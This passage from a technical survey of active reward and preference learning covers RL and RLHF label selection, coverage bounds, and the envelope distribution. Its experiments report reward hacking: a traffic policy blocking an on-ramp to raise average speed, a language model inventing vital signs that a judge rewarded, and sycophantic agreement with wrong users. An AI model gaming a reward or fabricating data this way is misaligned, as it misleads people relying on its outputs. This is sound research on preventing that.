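*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) combines this kind of exploration with a small number of labels. People judge single actions as good or bad. Let f*(z) be the probability that a person calls the state-action pair z good. The true reward is 1 if f*(z) > 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses a class F of functions and assumes that it contains f*. The algorithm then does the following.

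1. It explores without a reward and keeps every state-action pair it visits. The pairs visited at a given step of the task form the pool for that step.
2. For each pair z in a pool, it computes the *disagreement bonus* b(z). This is the largest difference |f(z) − f′(z)| between any two functions in F that nearly agree on the pairs already chosen for labelling, meaning that their squared differences on those pairs add up to at most β².
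3. It adds the pair with the largest bonus to the list and recomputes the bonuses, until the list has N pairs.
4. People judge all the listed pairs. The algorithm fits f by least squares and gives a reward of 1 wherever the fitted probability exceeds one half.
5. It plans a policy with this reward and the transitions it observed while exploring.

Steps 2 and 3 don't use the labels, so people can judge the whole list in one batch. If the functions in F are linear in d features, and we ignore any limits on the weights, the bonus is β times the square root of φᵀM⁻¹φ, where M is the sum of φφᵀ over the list. In this case the algorithm picks the candidate with the largest variance factor, as Frank-Wolfe does for the classical designs.

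For nonlinear functions, the *eluder dimension* takes over the role of d. Call z ε-dependent on a list of pairs if any two functions in F whose squared differences on the list add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at z. Labels on the list then already determine f(z) to within about ε. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε. It counts how often a new pair can still be a surprise. (Kong and Yang divide by log(1/ε) and let ε go to zero, which removes a logarithmic factor.)

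For linear functions, the eluder dimension is of order d. It can be large even when F is small. Suppose there are 1,000 actions and F contains 1,000 functions, each rating a different action good and all the others bad. Learning that one action is bad gives almost no information about the others, and the eluder dimension at small scales is 999.

### Why the target accuracy drops out

The number of labels in Kong and Yang's guarantee is of order

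H · dim² / Δ²

up to logarithms. Here dim is the larger of the eluder dimension and a measure of how many functions it takes to approximate F. The *margin* Δ is a number such that f* is always more than Δ away from one half. The target regret ε is missing from the formula, although the bounds for linear rewards earlier all grew like 1/ε².

The proof for one step of the task first shows that the bonuses of the N pairs, each measured when the pair was chosen, add up to at most order dim · √N. A pair's bonus never increases as the list grows, and each chosen pair had the largest bonus in the pool at the time. So at the end, no bonus in the pool exceeds the average of those N bonuses, which is at most of order dim/√N. With N of order dim²/Δ², every bonus is below Δ/2.

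The fitted function and f* nearly agree on the labelled pairs, so they differ by at most Δ/2 anywhere in the pool. A rounding step adds at most another Δ/2. Since f* is more than Δ away from one half, the fitted probability is on the same side as f*. With high probability, the learned reward is therefore exactly right for every pair in the pool.

This works because the reward is either 0 or 1, so rounding removes the error once the estimate is close enough to round correctly. If the true reward were 0.70 and the estimate 0.69, the remaining error could still contribute to regret, and halving it would take four times as many labels. With binary rewards, a lower target regret requires more exploration but no more labels. If the number of states is finite, exploration takes order H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes.

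The margin is a strong assumption. Δ is 0.3 if people give the right verdict at least 80% of the time on every pair, but if they are right only 55% of the time on some pair, Δ is 0.05 and the bound is 36 times larger. When an action splits people evenly, there is no margin and the theorem doesn't apply, though Kong and Yang extend the method to a weaker noise condition. They also extend it to rewards with a fixed number of levels, but the argument doesn't cover rewards that vary continuously.

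Their simulation used random two-step tasks with 20 states, five features and a margin of 0.05, after removing states that violated the margin. The algorithm needed about 70 labels to reduce regret to 0.02 and about 150 to reduce it to 0.01. Random choice from the same pool needed about 200 to reach 0.02. Higher accuracy required more labels in this range, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. For these tasks, H · dim²/Δ² is about 20,000 even without the constants, so the simulation stopped long before the point where the theorem guarantees an exactly correct reward.

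### Comparing whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also explore first, but people compare two whole trajectories. They assume Bradley-Terry choices and a reward that is linear in known features. Their algorithm, REGIME, has these steps:

1. Learn the transitions by reward-free exploration, and use them to estimate φ_π for every policy.
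2. Find the two policies π and π′ with the largest (φ_π − φ_π′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ_π − φ_π′), where Σ describes the differences covered so far. Add the new difference to Σ and repeat until there are N pairs of policies.
3. Run both policies in each pair once and have people compare the two trajectories.
4. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood and return the policy with the highest learned value.

The policies are chosen without using any reward, so the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards, as long as each is linear in the same features. Keeping regret to at most ε takes on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, powers of H and bounds on the features and weights. The numbers of states and actions affect only the number of unlabelled trajectories, which is of order (S²A·d + κ²d²)/ε² when the number of states is finite. An earlier method, by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues,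 needed a human comparison for every pair of trajectories, so the number of labels also grew with S²A.

The bound contains the square of κ, the factor from the previous section, which is a much bigger problem for long trajectories than for single answers. If each of ten steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 10, which makes κ about 22,000.

Zhan and colleagues therefore also study a version where people compare two actions in the same state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. κ then depends on how much a single wrong action can reduce the total reward. If that is at most 1, κ is about 5, however long the task is. But people must judge what each action would lead to under optimal behaviour, which they may not know, whereas someone comparing two complete trajectories can see how each one turned out.

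Step 2 of REGIME is also a computational obstacle, because finding the most uncertain pair of policies is hard in general.

### Random rewards instead of a hard search

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) avoids that search by using random rewards. In each round, its algorithm draws reward weights θ̃ from a normal distribution with covariance β²V⁻¹, where V is the design matrix of the comparisons so far plus a small multiple of the identity. It then trains a policy on the reward θ̃ᵀφ with an ordinary reinforcement learning method and has people compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

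The random weights vary most in the directions that earlier comparisons covered least, so the trained policies tend to move in those directions. In each round, with a probability of at least about 9%, the random weights are at least as favourable to some new policy as any weights still consistent with the data. This is enough for the proof, even though the method doesn't find the most uncertain policy every time.

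The distribution can be centred on the current estimate, which keeps regret low during training, or on zero, which ignores the reward learned so far and only explores. The exploring version returns a policy with regret at most ε after on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons. This bound is larger than REGIME's by a factor of d and smaller by a factor of κ. With ten features and κ = 22,000, κd³ is 22 million, while REGIME's κ²d² is 48 billion. However, the bounds have different constants, and neither figure is a realistic number of comparisons to collect.

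The theory assumes one near-optimal training run per comparison, and a person has to answer before the next round can start. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore propose a second version that collects trajectory pairs in batches. A batch ends when the determinant of the design matrix, counting the unlabelled pairs, has grown by a fixed factor. A greedy D-optimal rule then picks pairs to label and stops when the determinant reaches the value it would have if people had labelled every pair in the batch once. The number of batches is at most of order d · log T for T rounds, and people can label a whole batch in parallel. The regret accumulated during training stays within a constant factor of the original bound. Batching isn't guaranteed to reduce the number of labels, because in the worst case any method whose total regret grows like √T needs a number of labels proportional to T.

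The experiments tested the algorithms on balancing a pole on a cart, using the task's built-in reward to generate the comparisons. Each of 30 rounds trained the policy for 30 steps and produced five pairs of trajectories. All versions performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, and the one with the D-optimal rule did best with the fewest labels. The basic algorithm used at most 150 comparisons, whereas training on the true reward used almost five million reward evaluations. However, cart-pole is a simple task, and the experiments used no human labels.

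### Asking only what separates the best policies

These methods all use labels to learn the reward throughout the reachable part of the environment, including places that no good policy would visit. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the waste with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four items, the robot has only four moves, and two routes could be the best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. Two ratings are enough, whereas a method that learns the whole reward uses four. As in the coverage condition, errors about the cherry and the pear cancel out when the two routes are compared.

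IDRL starts from a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and trains a policy on each to get a set of plausibly optimal candidates. It then finds the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most. It uses the answer to update the distribution, then repeats the process.

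With normal distributions, this means choosing the query that leaves the smallest variance in

Σ (μ_π₁ − μ_π₂) · r

for the two chosen policies. It is a c-optimal design whose vector c changes as some policies stop being plausible. An overrated place like answer C would also come up for labelling, as long as the distribution gave a high reward there a reasonable probability, because a policy that goes there would then be among the candidates.

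The clearest results came from a task in which a simulated robot had to move forward along a corridor and stop at a goal. Each method could use up to 20 ratings of short clips, and the table shows the regret of the resulting policy for two kinds of robot.

| How queries were chosen | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn the most about the reward as a whole | 13.3 | 17.2 |
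| IDRL, updating the candidate policies 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updating them once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to learn as much as possible about the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random. The rewards IDRL learned were accurate where it mattered for choosing a policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than the method that learns about the whole reward. On eight standard robot-control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few, including HalfCheetah. IDRL also needs much more computation. In the corridor, the full version took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the alternatives, because it has to keep retraining the candidate policies. Lindner and colleagues add that the learned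 reward may not suit another environment. For example, if the robot later gets a fifth move and can reach the pear, it will have had no feedback on whether the pear is worth picking up.

### Repairing a reward that someone wrote

Developers can often write a reward that is roughly right, but they then need to find where it is wrong. PBRR, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), keeps the written reward and learns a correction g to add to it. It trains a policy on the current reward, has people compare that policy's trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, updates g and repeats. The reference policy might imitate a few human demonstrations. Optimization steers the trained policy toward behavior that the current reward overrates, so people label trajectories where harmful errors are likely.

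If people prefer the reference trajectory but the written reward ranks it lower, a correction could either raise the reward of the reference trajectory or lower that of the optimized one, and the comparison alone doesn't show which is right. PBRR favours lowering the optimized trajectory's reward, on the assumption that written rewards usually fail by overrating something. It also discourages corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both preferences weaken over the iterations in case the assumption is wrong.

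The regret bound applies to a more cautious version of the algorithm. The bound assumes that the total reward of a trajectory is linear in known features, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features and weights have known size limits. This version can compare the optimized policy with the reference policy only if both could still be the best given the data and the uncertainty about their difference is within a factor C₁ of the largest uncertainty for any such pair. Otherwise, it compares the most uncertain such pair. With known transitions, the total regret over T rounds is then at most of order C₁κd√T. This is C₁ times the bound for always choosing the most uncertain pair, so it shows no benefit from starting with a nearly correct reward.

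The experiments ran without the fallback because finding the most uncertain pair is intractable for the complex rewards they used. The regret bound therefore doesn't cover these experiments. A separate theorem guarantees that, without the fallback, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. But that theorem assumes noiseless labels that reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour, while the experiments used noisy labels based on total reward.

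Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, highway traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid. In the traffic task, the written reward was average vehicle speed, which the trained policy raised by blocking the on-ramp so that no one could merge. They compared PBRR with alternatives that included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the reference policy. After two corrections, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and outperformed the reference policy on each. The results are averages over only three runs per method, and all the labels were simulated.

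Even with a randomly initialized reference policy, PBRR matched or beat all the alternatives, so the reference doesn't have to be good for the comparisons to be useful. Optimizing the repaired reward for longer did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task the policy eventually got worse, presumably because further training reached errors that none of the comparisons had revealed.

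## Which outputs should be labelled before a language model is optimized?

A language model can write any answer without first having to reach a state, but there are too many answers to run Frank-Wolfe over all of them. Training penalizes moving away from the starting model, so the labels only have to cover the policies that penalized training can produce.

### What the penalty rules out

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from the starting model π₀:

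KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if π gives an answer that π₀ never gives. Training against a reward f maximizes

(average of f under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

As noted earlier, the solution is π_f(y) = π₀(y) · exp(βf(y)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for f and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

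(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_f)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so π_f is the unique maximizer. The same line shows that if r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, the policy trained on r̂ scores exactly KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r)/β lower than π_r on the true objective. In this section, regret means this shortfall, which excludes the reward that π_r itself loses because of the penalty. In the four-answer example with β = 4, π_r answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, so its average reward is 0.97, whereas always answering A would give 1.

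The trained policy must score at least as well as the starting model π₀ on the objective, so its KL divergence from π₀ is at most β times the range of the reward model's scores. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to prove that labels on π₀'s answers need to cover only the policies within it.

However, limiting KL divergence doesn't limit how much more likely a single answer can become. The earlier limit of 55 at β = 4 applies only to exact optimization, which real training doesn't reach. A policy with a KL divergence of 4 could give one answer 10% of the time even if π₀ was 6 × 10¹⁷ times less likely to give it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise notes that a KL constraint determines which policies need coverage without bounding the ratio. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak a form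 of pessimism to guarantee low regret when the labels cover only the best policy.

The penalty must also apply to what the model writes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons, treating (1/β) · log(π/π₀) as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore enforces the penalty only on answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, only two of which π₀ ever produces. A model trained with DPO can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still move some probability to the third, which makes its KL divergence from π₀ infinite. Their variant, HyPO, adds a penalty computed on unlabelled answers newly sampled from the model during training. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by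 GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%.

### From coverage to regret

Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who already has a cheap reward j, such as another language model that grades answers (a *judge*), and can afford n expert labels to correct it before training. With r̂ as the corrected reward, their regret bound from earlier is, in symbols,

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(r̂ − r)

Here C, the coverage factor, is the largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all t between 0 and 1, where π_t is the policy trained on (1 − t)r̂ + tr.

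The proof follows the policy as the reward changes gradually from r̂ to r. Differentiating log Z twice along this path gives

KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r) = β² · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_π_t(r̂ − r) dt

The variance under π_t is at most C times the variance under ρ, and the integral of 1 − t is one half. Dividing by β gives the bound.

This bound grows with the square of the error in the reward, whereas earlier bounds grew in proportion to the error. If the error variance falls like 1/n, where n is the number of labels, the regret bound does too, so halving the bound takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves a related result for labels collected during training. For a family of penalties that includes KL, total regret over T rounds grows only like log T. The improvement depends on keeping β fixed, because optimizing harder increases β and usually C.

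### The envelope distribution

Since C depends on the unknown true reward, Dandapanthula and colleagues choose a class of rewards that contains r, r̂ and all mixtures of the two, and define the *envelope* π̄(y) as the highest probability that training on any reward in the class could give to output y. The worst-case coverage factor of ρ is then the largest value of π̄(y)/ρ(y). The largest value can't be smaller than the average under ρ, which is Σ π̄(y), and the distribution

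ρ*(y) = π̄(y) / Σ π̄

achieves exactly that. Yuri Shtarkov proved this in 1987 for a problem in data compression. It is also the coverability argument again, applied only to policies that penalized training can produce.

For the class, they take all rewards close to the judge. The difference between a reward in the class and j may vary by at most S between any two outputs, and its standard deviation may be at most M on the outputs of π_j, the model trained against the uncorrected judge. The reward that makes output y most likely raises the score of y alone, by as much as the class allows. With s = π_j(y), this gives

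π̄(y) = s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−β · min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S)))

The table applies the formula to the four-answer example, with β = 4, S = 2 and M = 1. The judge is the learned reward that scores the worthless answer C at 1.01.

| Labelling distribution | A | B | C | D | Worst-case coverage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 97 |
| Model trained against the judge | 0.693 | 0.294 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 1,828 |
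| Envelope | 0.298 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.115 | 3.4 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

Labelling all four answers equally often is nearly as good as using the envelope, so the formula adds little when someone can list the outputs. The formula is more useful for free text because it gives few labels to outputs that no reward in the class could make common, which are those whose probability under π_j is far below exp(−βS).

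The envelope minimizes the coverage factor, but the regret bound also contains the variance of the error, which depends on ρ too. Dandapanthula and colleagues replace the variance with S², which it can't exceed under any ρ. The simplified bound, (β/2) · S² · C, is smallest for the envelope. In the example this bound is 27, but no policy's regret can exceed 2.1, so the bound is uninformative until the labels have reduced the error. They also acknowledge that a developer usually can't check whether the true reward lies in the class. The judge's largest errors may be on outputs that no expert has seen.

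### Drawing from the envelope

To sample from the envelope, a developer trains a model against the uncorrected judge, then draws outputs from it. The sampler keeps each output with probability exp(−βS) · π̄(y)/π_j(y), and experts label the outputs it keeps. In the four-answer example, this takes about 890 draws for each output kept. In small simulated problems, the number of draws ranged from about one to 2.5 × 10⁴⁵.

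Another way is to add a bonus of (1/β) · log(π̄(y)/π_j(y)) to the judge's score and train a second model on the sum. If training were exact, the second model would produce the envelope distribution. In the simulations, one optimizer recovered this distribution every time, but a version that estimated its gradients from samples succeeded in only 81 of 486 runs at the highest β. Dandapanthula and colleagues haven't yet shown that the method works for a real language model.

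Long texts are also a problem, because each one has a tiny probability. For moderate S, every clinical note has s far below exp(−βS), so the sampler keeps nearly everything and the envelope is almost the same as π_j. In the experiment with clinical notes, S was chosen separately for each transcript, from a range of 2 to 256, so that the sampler would keep about 80% of its draws. The judge's scores and the reference scores both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between them can't vary by more than 2. S was therefore a tuning parameter rather than an estimate of how wrong the judge might be.

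### Many rare bad outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues also work out how many labels their model with K rare bad outputs requires when each label corrects only one output's score. Let ε again be the starting model's total probability of a bad output. If optimization is strong enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

- labels on the starting model's outputs fail if there are at most (K/2ε) · log(K/(8 log(1/δ))) of them
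- labels drawn from the envelope succeed if there are at least 2(K + 1) · log(K/δ)
- labels drawn independently from any distribution fail if there are at most (K/2) · log(K/(8 log(1/δ)))

For K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, even 186,000 labels on the starting model's outputs are too few, and at least a dozen bad outputs keep their inflated scores. About 20,000 labels on outputs from the envelope are enough. If the judge scores bad outputs 1 higher than the good one and β = 10, a dozen bad outputs with inflated scores are enough to make the trained model give a bad output at least 73% of the time.

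The last bound shows that every distribution needs at least about 1,900 random draws, so no other distribution could need far fewer. Random drawing is wasteful here, because a developer who could list the 1,000 bad outputs would need only 1,000 labels.

The envelope also uses labels on rare harmless outputs, because it can't distinguish them from harmful ones in advance. In simulations with four bad outputs, which the judge overrated by different amounts, removing 90% of the regret took up to 16 labels when there was one good output and up to 64 when there were thirteen.

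### Experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy

In the first experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and the larger Qwen3-8B graded the notes for completeness. Qwen3-8B gave credit for documented vital signs even if Qwen3-4B had made them up. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note reported a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, and Qwen3-8B gave it full marks.

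GPT-5.6 Terra provided the true scores in place of physicians. For each method, another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's grading instructions. Qwen3-4B was then trained with DPO on the new grades. The procedure was run three times. After 128 updates, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight labelled notes came from the starting model, compared with 1.0% when they came from the envelope. The rate before training was 1.6%.

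The estimated difference between the two methods is large but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5 to 41 percentage points. There was no difference after 32 updates, when both rates were 0.5%. Quality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with labels from the starting model and rose to 0.658 with labels from the envelope. The envelope labels prevented harm, but training with them hardly improved the notes.

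Both sets of labels led to new rules against unsupported claims. The instructions based on envelope labels gave the lowest score to any invented vital sign, while those based on the starting model's notes only reduced or capped the score. With eight examples, including the worst cases may help mainly by making the correction strict enough. One earlier run with older models and a different stand-in for physicians gave a similar result, with rates of 17.4% and 0.2%.

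The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge was instructed to reward agreement. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the result of optimization exactly, without training. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% of the time after optimization against the uncorrected judge at β = 4. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

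This is strong evidence against labelling only outputs the starting model tends to produce. It is weaker evidence for the envelope formula, because the envelope sampled the wrong answer about half the time, much as an even split would. Seeing all 116 answers, two for each of 58 questions, took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model, but each answer could have been labelled once without any sampling.

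### Labelling the optimized model instead

Anyone who can sample from the envelope has already trained a model against the judge, and could label that model's outputs directly. Labelling them would be one round of *iterated RLHF*, the practice of collecting new labels as the model changes. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared the two approaches on clinical notes after 64 updates.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
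|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.7 |
| Model trained against the judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.6 |

Labelling the optimized model's outputs did at least as well as the envelope, and it led to fewer unsupported claims, a difference that was statistically clear. Of the 24 notes each method picked, 17 were the same, which is expected when the sampler keeps most of what it draws. In the trivia task the envelope did better. After 256 labels its error was 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for labelling the optimized model's outputs.

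The envelope's advantage was largest in the simulations, where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The optimized model concentrated on the most overrated output, so labelling its samples corrected that score but left the other three scores uncorrected. Regret stayed above 3.4 at every budget with these labels, but fell below 0.2 with 64 envelope labels. Further rounds of training and labelling should expose the other overrated outputs one after another. Samples from the optimized model also reveal little about good outputs that the judge underrates, because optimization makes the model less likely to produce them.

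For a language model, labelling the optimized model's outputs therefore seems the better first choice, because it requires no assumption about how wrong the judge is and the envelope has not yet outperformed it on long texts.

### Labelling in rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated several rounds of RLHF, using a separate reward model as the true reward. The gap between learned and true reward shrank from round to round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, although it limited how far optimization could go.

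*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting comparisons in rounds helps. It analyzes DPO with linear features and Bradley-Terry labels, where each new batch of comparisons comes from the latest model. If the batch is large enough, the next model is close enough to the target that its outputs provide better coverage. This makes the next batch more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

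Let C be the worst-case coverage factor over starting models whose weights are within distance R of the target weights. Getting within ε of the target weights takes about C/ε² comparisons if they all come from the starting model. Collecting comparisons in rounds takes about the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), and the number of rounds grows only like log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the first method needs about 100,000 comparisons and the second about 3,900, ignoring constants and the number of features.

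The first batch must still contain about C comparisons. Collecting comparisons in rounds means fewer are needed to refine a model already trained on the relevant answers, but it doesn't help find answers the model almost never gives.

Kim and colleagues remove this dependence on the starting model by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution based on G-optimal design. Two rounds are then enough, each with on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons. But the developer has to compute an optimal design over all possible answers to every prompt, which is impractical for free text.

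### Exploring on purpose

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated labelling can fail badly without deliberate exploration. Its example has only two answers, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. Even with fresh labels every round, DPO has a constant probability of never coming within 1/8 of the optimum during the first exp(β/8)/2 rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 100 but fewer than two at β = 10, so the result matters only for very strong optimization.

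XPO changes DPO in two ways. In each round, a person compares an answer from the current model with one from the starting model. The model then trains on all comparisons so far, with an extra term that lowers the probability of the starting model's answers. This term pushes the model towards answers that could still be excellent given the data. If such an answer is bad, the comparison provides evidence against it.

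The number of comparisons XPO needs is proportional to the coverability of the task instead of the coverage of the starting model. The starting model must give some probability to every answer that matters, but that probability can be exponentially small in β. The bound also contains a factor of exp(4R), where R is now the largest possible reward. This factor is about 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. The basic algorithm updates the model after every comparison, though Xie and colleagues say that the guarantee still holds with larger batches and fewer rounds. The training objective is non-convex, and they expect it to become harder to optimize as β grows.

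*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) argues that such algorithms often collect the wrong comparisons. VPO, a close relative of XPO, draws both answers from the current model. In one example with three answers, it is uncertain how two bad answers compare with the good one, so VPO favours the bad answers and keeps comparing them with each other. Those comparisons give no information about the good answer. With probability at least 16%, VPO's regret stays above one half for exp(βR)/2 rounds, or about 11,000 for β = 10 and R = 1.

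XPO avoids this by always including an answer from the starting model, but that answer may be so bad that the current model's answer wins every time. The comparisons then can't show which of two good answers is better. Li and Yan prove that this can also last for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range, although the regret they prove is only 0.01, with probability 1/64.

One method compares an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model, so the answers used for comparison improve over time. Total regret over T rounds then grows like T^((1+β)/(1+2β)), which is close to √T when β is large, and depends only polynomially on the reward range. If the starting model favours a clearly worse answer over a better one by a factor of k, the bound is multiplied by k^(1/β). At β = 100, even k = 1,000,000 raises it by only 15%. But the proof covers only a single prompt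 with a fixed list of answers, and it requires a model update after every comparison. The bound also grows with the length of the list, so the result doesn't yet provide a useful guarantee for free text.

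## Does active preference learning beat random sampling?

Developers who train whole networks use simpler rules than these exploration algorithms. They sample a pool of answers, score them with the current model, and send the most promising pair for labelling. These rules clearly beat random selection in some experiments and lose to it in others, and hardly any of the experiments measure regret.

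### What each rule looks for

Many of these rules need an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. This usually comes from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same labels. Often the members are small output layers on one shared network. They tend to give different scores where the labels don't determine the reward.

Suppose an ensemble scores three answers to a prompt, with P at 2 ± 0.2, Q at 1.8 ± 0.6 and R at 0 ± 0.2.

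| Rule | Pair it picks | What it pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | P and Q | the comparison whose outcome is least certain |
| Small predicted margin | P and Q | near-ties |
| Large predicted margin | P and R | clear differences, or confident mistakes |
| Double Thompson sampling | P and Q | answers that could be the best |
| Large plausible gap | Q and R, or P and R | a strong answer against a weak one |

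*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures *disagreement* by a vote among the ensemble members. If a fraction p of them predicts that the first option wins, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when the vote splits evenly. InfoMax, one of the rules tested in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the width of the interval for the winning probability. For P against Q, this interval runs from 35% to 73%, wider than for either other pair.

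*Thompson sampling* randomly draws a plausible reward for each answer and picks the answer with the highest reward. Doing this twice gives two answers that could each be the best. Melikidze and colleagues instead propose two rules for finding pairs with a large gap in quality. DRTS picks the answer with the highest reward in one random draw and the answer with the lowest reward in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance that the first answer beats the second, which is 93% for Q against R.

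*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses *entropy* to select prompts rather than pairs. It samples several answers to each prompt, averages their negative log-probabilities, and ranks the prompts with the least predictable answers first. Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, prompts that need long answers tend to score high even if the content is predictable.

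Some of these rules have guarantees in the settings where theorists first studied them. Double Thompson sampling limits total regret, and InfoMax limits the number of comparisons needed to identify the best answer. But the proofs require intervals that contain the true reward with high probability, and the spread of a neural ensemble doesn't guarantee this. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use disagreement among ensemble members to search for a reward model's mistakes, but caution that the members may agree on a wrong preference.

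*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) loses the guarantee of its original rule when it switches to one that uses DPO's implicit reward, and argues that a guarantee for neural networks would not have been strong anyway. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that APO's guarantee depends on assumptions about the preference model. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a bound with neural approximation, but only for its own exploration algorithm. None of these results covers an ensemble, entropy or gap rule on a network with every layer trained.

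### Disagreement is a rough guide to error

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose queries by the disagreement among three reward predictors. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs on which the predictors' outputs varied most. Random choice did better on some tasks when they compared the two methods using 700 simulated labels on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. They called the disagreement rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of the information instead.

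Later robot experiments had similar results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing queries by disagreement helped in some tasks, notably opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. *LEMUR* (2026) picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed and found only a modest gain over uniform sampling. Showing people longer stretches of behaviour in each query mattered more.

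*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), the first careful test of active preference learning for language models, found no benefit over random sampling. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on human comparisons of summaries. For each new label, up to 4,096 in total, they drew 16 existing comparisons at random and used a rule to choose one. Choosing the least certain comparison, choosing the one with the highest ensemble variance, and Thompson sampling all gave about the same accuracy as random choice over five runs.

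Gleave and Irving found two likely reasons. First, a model can be unsure about a comparison because it lacks data or because people themselves disagree, and the least-certain rule doesn't distinguish between the two. It therefore uses labels on comparisons where people's answers are close to random. Second, ensemble variance should separate these two kinds of uncertainty, but here it was a poor measure of error. Gleave and Irving trained a stand-in labeller on the full dataset so that they knew the true probabilities, and the rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error never exceeded 0.36. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained network. They also caution that choosing among existing pairs may understate what active learning could do with newly written ones.

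### Random selection in online training

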